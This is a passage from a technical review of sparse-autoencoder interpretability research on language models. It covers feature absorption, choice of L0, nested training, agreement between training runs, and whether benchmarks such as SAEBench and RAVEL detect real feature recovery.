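Their proof shows why the true dictionary is unstable. Tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. On inputs where feature $j$ is present but its own latent has lost the competition for a place, the tilt recovers some of what is missing, and the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Everywhere else the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the slope of the expected loss is

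$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j \mid A] < 0 ,$$

where $A$ is the event that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present without its latent, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the features' strengths.

The proof always predicts a tilt towards $j$, because strengths are positive, but the trained autoencoders tilted away from negatively correlated features and did not tilt when features were uncorrelated. The proof leaves out biases, which may explain the difference. If the decoder bias supplies the average amount of feature $j$, a tilt helps only when feature $j$ is more or less common than average on the inputs where latent $i$ fires.

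Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing L0 by how much the decoder columns overlap. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should be more similar than they need to be. For a dictionary of $m$ latents, the score is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| .$$

To choose L0, researchers train autoencoders at a range of values and look for the lowest score. On the synthetic data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. An autoencoder for Llama-3.2-1B also had a clear minimum, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B was nearly flat over a wide range. In both models, the score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and small sets of latents worked best as classifiers near that point. The estimated correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200–250. Most of the openly available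 autoencoders surveyed had an L0 below 100.

They recommend the score mainly for ruling out L0 values that are too low. This caution seems right, because the argument for the score assumes that features are perpendicular, and related features in a language model may really have similar directions. A single L0 may also not suit every latent in a dictionary. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to fire too readily while others still seemed too restricted. In the first-letter study, latents were the best classifiers at an L0 of 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones, well below 200, and the best value differed between letters. Even the right L0 does not guarantee that an autoencoder recovers the features, as the failures in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests showed.

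If L0 has to change during training, starting high is safer. Autoencoders that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong ones.

### Does nested training help?

The kind of absorption worked out above needs an encoder row that differs from the decoder column. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that tying the weights, which makes the two identical, can prevent absorption. But TopK can stop the parent latent from firing even with tied weights. Suppose $k = 1$ and the two tied latents are $v_p$ and $(v_p + v_c)/\sqrt2$. A token with both features gives readings of 1 and 1.41, so only the combined latent fires. A token with the parent alone gives readings of 1 and 0.71, so only the parent latent fires. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the parent latent doesn't fire when the child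 feature is also present.

Matryoshka training is the remedy with the most evidence. Its nested loss requires the first group of latents to reconstruct the input on its own, so a specific latent outside the group can't compensate there for a general latent that fails to fire. Suppose the first group in the parent-and-child example contains only the parent latent. If that latent doesn't fire when the child is present, the first group loses the parent's contribution on 10% of tokens, which adds 0.10 to the squared error. The L1 penalties for the two levels fall by about $0.16\lambda$ in total, so full absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.6, a penalty strong enough to shrink a lone feature of strength 1 by about 30%.

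Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders with five nested groups on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with other designs, including BatchTopK at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka latents also overlapped less with one another. A second, smaller autoencoder trained on the decoder columns explained 55% of their variance for the largest BatchTopK dictionary and 42% for the Matryoshka one. High overlap can come from composite latents, such as one for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

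A tenfold drop in absorption is well worth the loss of two percentage points of explained variance, and at higher L0 values the model's predictions degraded no more than with BatchTopK. Training took about 50% longer. Using ten groups instead of five reduced absorption slightly further, but it degraded the model's predictions more and made latents harder to explain. Giving less weight to the small groups restored the predictions but brought back some of the absorption.

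The more serious drawback is hedging, since each inner group is in effect a very narrow autoencoder. A first group with only the parent latent has the lowest error when that latent tilts 22.5 degrees towards the child, as before. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the parent's encoder row and absorption adds a negative amount, so they propose balancing the two. In a toy example with three equally common children, multiplying the inner group's loss by 0.25 made the two nearly cancel. When the children differed in frequency, no single multiplier worked for all of them. The most common child was still hedged and the rarest was still absorbed.

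On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers set the weight on each group's loss to a constant fraction of the weight on the next larger group's loss. A fraction of about 0.75 worked better than both ordinary training and standard Matryoshka training for classifying concepts with few latents, avoiding splits, and disabling one concept's probe without disturbing others. Higher fractions worked better on a closely related test of removing unwanted concepts, a discrepancy they could not fully explain.

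Errors in the first group may also have wider effects, since every nested reconstruction uses those latents. *SAE++* (2026) proves that Matryoshka training can amplify errors in shared latents, though the proof covers only a simplified linear model.

The nested loss also protects a parent only if its child belongs to a later group. In the autoencoders that Bussmann and colleagues trained, the last group holds 34,816 of the 65,536 latents. A fairly rare parent and its even rarer children could all be in that group, where training would favor absorption as much as in an ordinary autoencoder. The rate of 0.05 is little evidence about such cases, because first letters are common features. The design's lead on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark is also little evidence, because the dictionary there had no room for the rarer features. On the chess and Othello models, Matryoshka autoencoders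 matched other designs at low L0 and did slightly worse at L0 above about 150.

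## Whether repeated training finds the same features

Researchers can also check an autoencoder without a list of true features, by training it again. Training starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. The seed has nothing to do with the network under study, so a simple argument applies:

1. The network has one true set of features.
2. Training recovers that set.
3. Therefore two runs that differ only in their seed should learn the same latents, apart from their order.

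Sparse autoencoders trained repeatedly on the same network often learn different features. Either the network has no single set of features, or it has one and training fails to recover it. The second problem is milder if the dictionary is just too narrow to hold all the features, because each run then learns a different selection of genuine ones.

Agreement between runs would not prove that the latents are right, because all runs minimise the same loss and can share its biases. In the parent-and-child example of absorption from the last section, every run could learn the same two latents. The runs would then agree perfectly, but the latents' average cosine similarity with the true directions would be only $(1 + 0.71)/2 \approx 0.85$. Similarly, principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, normally returns the same directions each time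 it is run on the same data, whether or not they are features.

### Thirty percent in common

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. To compare two dictionaries, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder columns and once on the encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if both runs matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

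By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two of 131,072 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Overlap fell with wider dictionaries and larger $k$, and rose with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If each run drew genuine features from a large pool, and every feature had the same 42% chance of being found, a latent from one run would be missing from the other eight only $0.58^8 \approx 1\%$ of the time. So the chances must be very unequal, with some latents turning up in nearly every run and others in almost none. The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

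The unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on short fragments inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the first latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as the list of features the model uses.

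Every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team. This is a reason to distrust some earlier reports of agreement, in which researchers matched latents between Gemma Scope autoencoders trained on adjacent layers. Their success probably depended on the shared seed.

### Stitching dictionaries and taking latents apart

Researchers also choose the dictionary's width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by stitching, which moves latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one.

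If adding a latent from a wider dictionary to a narrower one lowers the reconstruction error, the latent contains information the narrower dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In that case, one can add the latent and others close to it while removing the narrower dictionary's latents that they resemble. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the narrower dictionary, using a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2.

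Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. By adding the new latents and then swapping the related groups, the researchers could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, with lower error on average at each step.

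The new latents in the wider dictionary show that the narrower one was incomplete, which is consistent with the existence of a true set of features. The matched latents are harder to reconcile with a true set, because some of them resembled several narrower latents at once, as composite latents would. For example, a dictionary could represent three colours and three shapes with six separate latents, two of them active per input, or with nine latents for the combinations, only one of them active per input.

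Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each column. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar width.

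The evidence is weaker on whether the network builds Einstein from these parts. The meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, and the remaining 45% could include a component specific to Einstein. Two real features with related meanings may also have overlapping directions, which the method would represent as a shared part. Distinguishing these cases would require interventions on the network. Leask and colleagues leave open the possibility that canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

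### Better agreement with other choices

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) objects to the pessimism that followed such results. It measures agreement between two runs with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which pairs their features one-to-one and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. The MCC used on synthetic data is calculated the same way, but with the true directions in place of the second run.

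TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M reached an agreement score of 0.80 between training runs. Two sets of random directions in that space would score about 0.15. For each autoencoder design, the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest agreement across three runs, so 0.80 is closer to the best result of careful tuning than to what an untuned autoencoder would give.

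Agreement was much higher for latents that fired often. Pairs that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent pairs. Pairs with higher cosine similarity also had more similar explanations. A language model rated the similarity of paired latents' explanations from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

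Song and colleagues compared agreement between runs with recovery of the true features on synthetic data, where those features are known. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the MCC with the true directions was 0.95, but the PW-MCC between two runs was only 0.77. The spare latents gave each run several good candidates for the same feature, and different runs kept different ones, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that a dictionary has missed the features. Song and colleagues suggest treating agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery, because it never exceeded recovery in their tests. Agreement can exceed recovery when the loss has a systematic bias, as in the parent-and-child example, where agreement is 1 and recovery is 0.85.

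### Features that persist as dictionaries grow

The strongest evidence for a common core of features comes from Peng and colleagues, whose theorems predict that a dictionary recovers common features first and keeps them as it grows. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors that two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, produced from about 90 million texts. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search.

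Most latents from the narrow dictionaries persisted in wider ones, which suggests that widening a dictionary does more than divide features ever more finely. In the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, 73% of the directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every one of the five wider dictionaries, as did 69% in the Nemotron one. When the researchers compared latents by when they fire, the figures were 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist.

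These percentages describe the narrow dictionary. The persistent Gemini directions, about 3,000 in total, make up only 2.3% of the widest dictionary, so they provide little evidence about whether its other latents are stable. Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with new seeds. The match rate between seeds fell from 91.8% at 512 latents to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768.

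The researchers also ran a harder test, in which they changed the training data. They split their datasets into those built from Wikipedia and those that weren't, and separately into two random halves, then trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on each part. Across pairs of training sets, 26–59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%, so similar data alone can't explain the overlap between the sparse dictionaries.

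A third experiment tracked how parent features split as dictionaries grew. In the 512-latent Gemini dictionary, one latent fired for the prefix "a", including on 96% of inputs that begin with "ab". At 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24% of those inputs, because "ab" now had a latent that combined "a" and "ab". At 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent fired on 95% of them and "ab" also had its own latent, so training a wider dictionary had apparently undone the split.

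Width may not be the reason, however, because Peng and colleagues also raised $k$ from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the widest. When they gave the narrower dictionaries the larger $k$, the dip disappeared, so having too few active latents seems to have caused this split.

That could reconcile the result with the Einstein latent. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared grew 128-fold in width, from 768 to 98,304 latents, while their L0 rose only from 35 to 44. A wide dictionary with so few active latents is likely to combine features. In the Gemini dictionaries, the latents for different two-letter prefixes had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 at 32,768 latents and almost zero at 131,072. This drop would be expected if the wider dictionary no longer mixed the shared "a" into each of them.

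### More training data

Runs may find different features because they were trained on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that a latent is paired with the same reference latent by encoder and by decoder, and "shared" means that both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7.

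| Activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

After 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 17% of the BatchTopK latents were shared. A researcher who stopped training once the error levelled off would get a good reconstruction from latents that were still changing.

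The "same partner" figures are weak evidence by themselves. In one such pair, a latent for the word "average" was matched with one for mathematical formatting. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print also occupy the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, in which case some of the agreement comes from the shared start.

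Even the stricter figures need a baseline for comparison, because two runs with 500 million activations each would not agree completely either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents of a smaller and a larger run converge as data grow if both runs pursue the same objective, the samples represent the same data, training reaches the best solution, and all best solutions contain the same latents. More data cannot ensure that the last two conditions hold.

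### Why the figures differ

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed picture of disagreement between seeds. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2's residual stream. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a match, defined as a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half the latents had matches in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% had matches in at most 5%. The nine Pythia runs implied a similarly uneven split.

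| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,072 | encoder and decoder match | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | encoder and decoder match | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | average cosine | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder match | 75% |
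| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | match at 0.7 | 54.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | match at 0.7 | 87% |

Results differ partly because studies measure matching differently. An average cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of latents match. If 42% of pairs had a cosine of 0.9 and the rest 0.4, the average would be 0.61. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore uses three measures: the average best cosine, the share of latents above 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoder to match. Limiting each latent to one partner matters less. Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose each got nearly the same result with and without that limit.

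Comparing latents by direction can also give a different answer from comparing them by when they fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the two measures can disagree completely, even between dictionaries that reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, two latents might both point along the "French" direction, with one firing only on French news and the other only on French poetry. Their cosine similarity would be 1 even though they never fire together.

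How often latents fire explains much of the remaining disagreement between runs. Wider dictionaries contain more latents that rarely fire, and these are less likely to recur across runs, so overlap falls with width in the studies of both language models and embeddings. Counting latents also makes the disagreement look larger than its effect on reconstruction. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked latents by their average squared activation. In three small language models, the weakest latents, which together made up a tenth of total squared activation, accounted for 28–40% of the difference between runs, while the strongest, which made up half, accounted for 16–29%. Rarity doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since Paulo and Belrose also found unmatched latents that fired often.

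The unstable latents in GPT-2 fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents of each kind, including four times as many unstable ones because they fired less often. Removing the unstable ones still affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. As a group, however, the unstable latents spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, so the runs had apparently divided the same region differently.

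In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 true features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So runs can disagree even when true features exist. They could also disagree because there is no single correct set of directions to find. For example, if a real network had a feature that filled a circle, with no special points on it, each run could divide the circle differently. We can't distinguish these two cases by comparing seeds, so the low overlap between runs on language models is evidence against reliable recovery but only weak evidence against the existence of true features.

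Agreement between runs helps detect one kind of false positive. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred across runs fell sharply, although the latents could still score well on automated explanations. They also built dictionaries from recurring latents. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as usual, with far fewer unstable latents. A researcher who wants to rely on a particular latent can at least check whether it recurs when training is repeated.

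### Conflicts that remain

Results differ on which design is most consistent. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 62, compared with 52% for TopK at 64. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between runs with ReLU. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent, but their ReLU dictionaries had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered the average and may explain part of the difference. The ReLU dictionary in GPT-2 was more stable but explained less of the variance, 83% against 89% for TopK. On small synthetic data, Song and colleagues measured a recovery of 0.63 for ReLU and 0.97 for TopK. Greater stability may therefore partly reflect a bias shared across runs.

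The $k$ that gives the most agreement between training runs may also not be the one that recovers features best. In GPT-2, the share of TopK latents that were stable across runs fell from 62% at $k = 32$ to 50% at $k = 80$, so tuning for agreement over that range would favor 32. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes latents mix features. The "a" prefix also split in the Gemini dictionaries when $k$ was small.

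Longer training helps only up to a point. The unstable share in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The largest open disagreement is whether larger dictionaries find the same features more consistently. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues expect them to converge if $k$ grows too. Peng and colleagues' own figure of 54.5% at 32,768 latents doesn't yet support that for rare features, and embeddings of whole texts may be easier to divide into stable topics than a language model's activations at each token. A direct test would be to train dictionaries from several seeds at each width on one language model's residual stream, raise $k$ along with the width, and track rare latents separately from common ones.

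## Whether standard benchmarks detect recovery

Researchers usually evaluate new autoencoder designs for language models on a shared set of proxy tests. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight of these tests and scored more than 200 autoencoders, with the main analysis on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At the usual L0 values, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight tests, although TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders reconstructed the activations better. Which design looks best can therefore depend on the test, so it matters whether the test scores track feature recovery.

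### Probing and automated interpretation

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can identify a labelled concept, such as "this text is in French" or "this biography describes a nurse". It has four steps:

1. Run 4,000 labelled texts through the model and the autoencoder, and average each latent's values over the tokens of each text.
2. Pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it.
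3. Fit a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to those $k$ latents alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

SAEBench repeats this test for 35 classification tasks from five datasets. A latent that fired exactly when the concept was present would give near-perfect accuracy on its own. Chanin measured an accuracy of 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five on a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.

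Automated interpretation starts from the latents instead of the concepts. One language model reads passages on which a latent fires, with the triggering tokens marked, and writes a description of the latent. A judge model then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages: the two on which the latent fires most strongly, two others on which it fires, and ten random ones. The judge predicts which passages make the latent fire, and the score is its accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents.

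A dictionary of real features should do well on this test if people have words for those features. But a score of 0.8 is not far above what a judge would get by always predicting that the latent is inactive. Most latents are inactive on nearly all random text, so that judge would get about 10 of the 14 passages right, or 71%. The test also does little to reveal gaps. The American-cities latent that never fires on Detroit would lose points only if one of the ten random passages mentioned Detroit.

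### Editing and deleting latents

Jing Huang and colleagues' RAVEL test measures whether an edit to the latents can change one fact and leave others alone. Suppose a model correctly outputs that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. The test copies some latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", decodes the result, and runs the rest of the model. An optimiser chooses which latents to copy, using 7,000 training examples. The cause score is how often the edit changes the target fact, so that the model places Paris in Japan. The isolation score is how often it preserves the other facts, so that the model still outputs that Parisians speak French. RAVEL's final score is the average of the two.

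If a dictionary had separate latents for a city's country and its language, its cause and isolation scores would both be close to 1. A method free to choose its own directions reached 0.87. An edit that did nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which averages to 0.5. Only the part of a RAVEL score above 0.5 is therefore meaningful, at least for autoencoders whose reconstructions preserve the model's knowledge.

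The last two tests ablate, or delete, latents. Karvonen and colleagues consider this stricter than editing, because changing a few latents can shift the model's behaviour, but removing a concept requires deleting every latent that carries it.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a biased probe. Researchers train the probe to tell professors from nurses, but give it only male professors and female nurses, so it partly learns to detect gender. They then delete the $n$ latents most relevant to gender and test the probe on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

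$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the probe's accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained on the right labels without the bias. If the deletion raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80 and the clean probe reaches 0.95, the score is 0.5. With good recovery, deleting a few gender latents should bring the score close to 1.

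Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. Researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as attorneys and dentists. They delete the latents that matter most for one class, then compare the harm to that class's probe with the harm to the others:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{accuracy lost on the targeted class} - \text{average accuracy lost on the other classes}.$$

If deleting the attorney latents lowers the accuracy of the attorney probe by 0.30 and that of the other probes by 0.05, the score is 0.25. With good recovery, deleting a few latents would greatly reduce accuracy on the targeted class and barely change it on the rest.

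### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues checked several of these measures against autoencoders that they had deliberately handicapped. They built three kinds:

- In the frozen-decoder version, every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder rows stay random, so training can set only each latent's threshold and the direction it writes.
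- In the soft-frozen version, the decoder can learn, but if a direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point falls below 0.8, the training procedure moves it back to that limit.

The autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report that baselines with random parts match fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, against 0.90 for the trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL score). If random parts do as well as learned ones, good scores can't be evidence that an autoencoder has learned the network's features.

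However, the three headline figures come from two different baselines. The interpretation and editing scores come from the soft-frozen version, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 with an L0 of 160.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
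| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches full training on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but barely exceeds 0.5 on RAVEL, the score for an edit that does nothing. Across the layers, models and designs in the study, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well, because three seeds are too few to detect small differences.

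The RAVEL results for the other two settings are even less informative. All the autoencoders, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and between 0.48 and 0.53 on Llama-3-8B. The baselines matched or nearly matched full training in both settings, but only because no autoencoder did much better than an edit that changes nothing. The models may already have copied the facts from the city's token to other positions by those layers.

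### How random are the baselines?

Each baseline still trains part of its weights. A frozen decoder gives every latent a random direction, but the encoder can still learn to make latents fire on the right inputs. Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents fire, so neither can detect wrong directions. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder directions among the latents of a trained Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, so that each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. Chanin also scored an autoencoder with random weights and the same L0.

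| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| SCR, ten latents deleted | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TPP, ten latents deleted | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All six tests scored the random autoencoder lower than the trained one, so they detect a complete absence of learning. The random autoencoder's 0.69 on automated interpretation is about what a judge would get by always predicting that the latent is inactive. Its 0.74 on probing is more troubling, because a reader who didn't know the baseline might mistake it for modest success. A large pool of candidate latents inflates the probing score, as it did for the untrained autoencoders on images.

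The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A unit direction $d$ at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,w,$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $w$ is a perpendicular unit vector that training can choose freely. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can raise that to about 0.6, or nearly 0.7 for the latent that happened to start closest.

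Such a latent would still fail the thresholds of 0.7 or 0.8 that most recovery studies use. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar point, calculating that there is effectively no chance that any soft-frozen direction can reach a given feature exactly. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature contains a lot of information about it, and the good scores may come from this learned part.

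A further experiment by Korznikov and colleagues supports this reading. They tightened the limit on the cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves a learned component of only 0.31, and the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. They take this small drop as more evidence that the test doesn't depend on learned directions. But a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start scored 0.56, so about two thirds of the soft-frozen decoder's advantage over 0.5 at the tighter limit came from the small component it could learn. Explained variance also rose, from 43% with the frozen decoder to 69% with the tighter limit.

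The frozen encoder is the clearest evidence that something other than learned features can score well on a test. Its latents fire according to random projections of the activation, yet about 30% of them scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation. Always predicting that the latent doesn't fire would score only 0.5, since half the test passages in this study made it fire. Many of these latents probably scored well because the network already gives similar texts similar activations, so the passages furthest along even a random direction tend to have something in common.

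So a high score on probing or automated interpretation is not evidence that the latents' directions are correct. The evidence against RAVEL is weaker, because the only baseline that matched fully trained autoencoders on that benchmark had partly learned its directions. These results don't show that fully trained autoencoders fail to recover features, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of autoencoders.

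### Interpretable latents in untrained networks

Researchers have also randomised the network instead of the autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes autoencoders trained on Pythia models of many sizes, some with their trained weights and some with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, automated interpretation gave similar scores to the autoencoders from both groups. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a high average score can't show that an autoencoder has found features the network learned to compute.

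The autoencoders in this result may still have found variables that are present in the activations. Random layers still pass on which token is present, so a latent that fires on the word "river" in an untrained network may have recovered a real variable, and it is also easy to describe. But this latent scores as highly as one for an abstract concept that only a trained network could represent. The published version of the study therefore recommends routinely running randomised baselines and measuring how abstract the latents are.

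In response, Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the trained Pythia-1B and of the same model before any training, using 100 million tokens for each. The autoencoders for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR. Those for the untrained model classified concepts about as well as, or worse than, raw coordinates of the residual stream.

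On automated interpretation, however, the trained model's advantage was small, which largely agrees with the original finding. The two studies also used different tests. In SAEBench, the judge decides which passages make a latent fire, whereas in the earlier study it decided whether the tokens highlighted in a passage fitted the description. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the difference in results.

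TPP wrongly scored the untrained model higher than the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy, and the probes start from different accuracies in the two models. Probes on the full residual stream reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the untrained one. The warning is reasonable, and it also applies to the favourable results. If the untrained model's activations contain less information about a concept, its autoencoder would score lower on probing even if it recovered all of that information.

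### An audit of the tests

Chanin examined six of SAEBench's scores in May 2026. The first check was whether a test gives the same result twice. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed of the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders tested once each must differ by about

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt2 \approx 3.93\,s$$

before one can conclude with 95% confidence that their true scores differ. The factor of $\sqrt2$ is there because both scores are noisy, and $t_{0.025,\,4} \approx 2.78$ allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs.

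For the second check, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on SynthSAEBench's synthetic data and built versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tests from the data's known features. A probing task might be to detect feature 1,347, or to detect feature 17 together with feature 1,098. Chanin then compared each test's ranking of the autoencoders with their ranking by MCC, the average cosine similarity between matched latents and true features. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Automated interpretation and RAVEL have no entry in the last column because they can only be run on real language.

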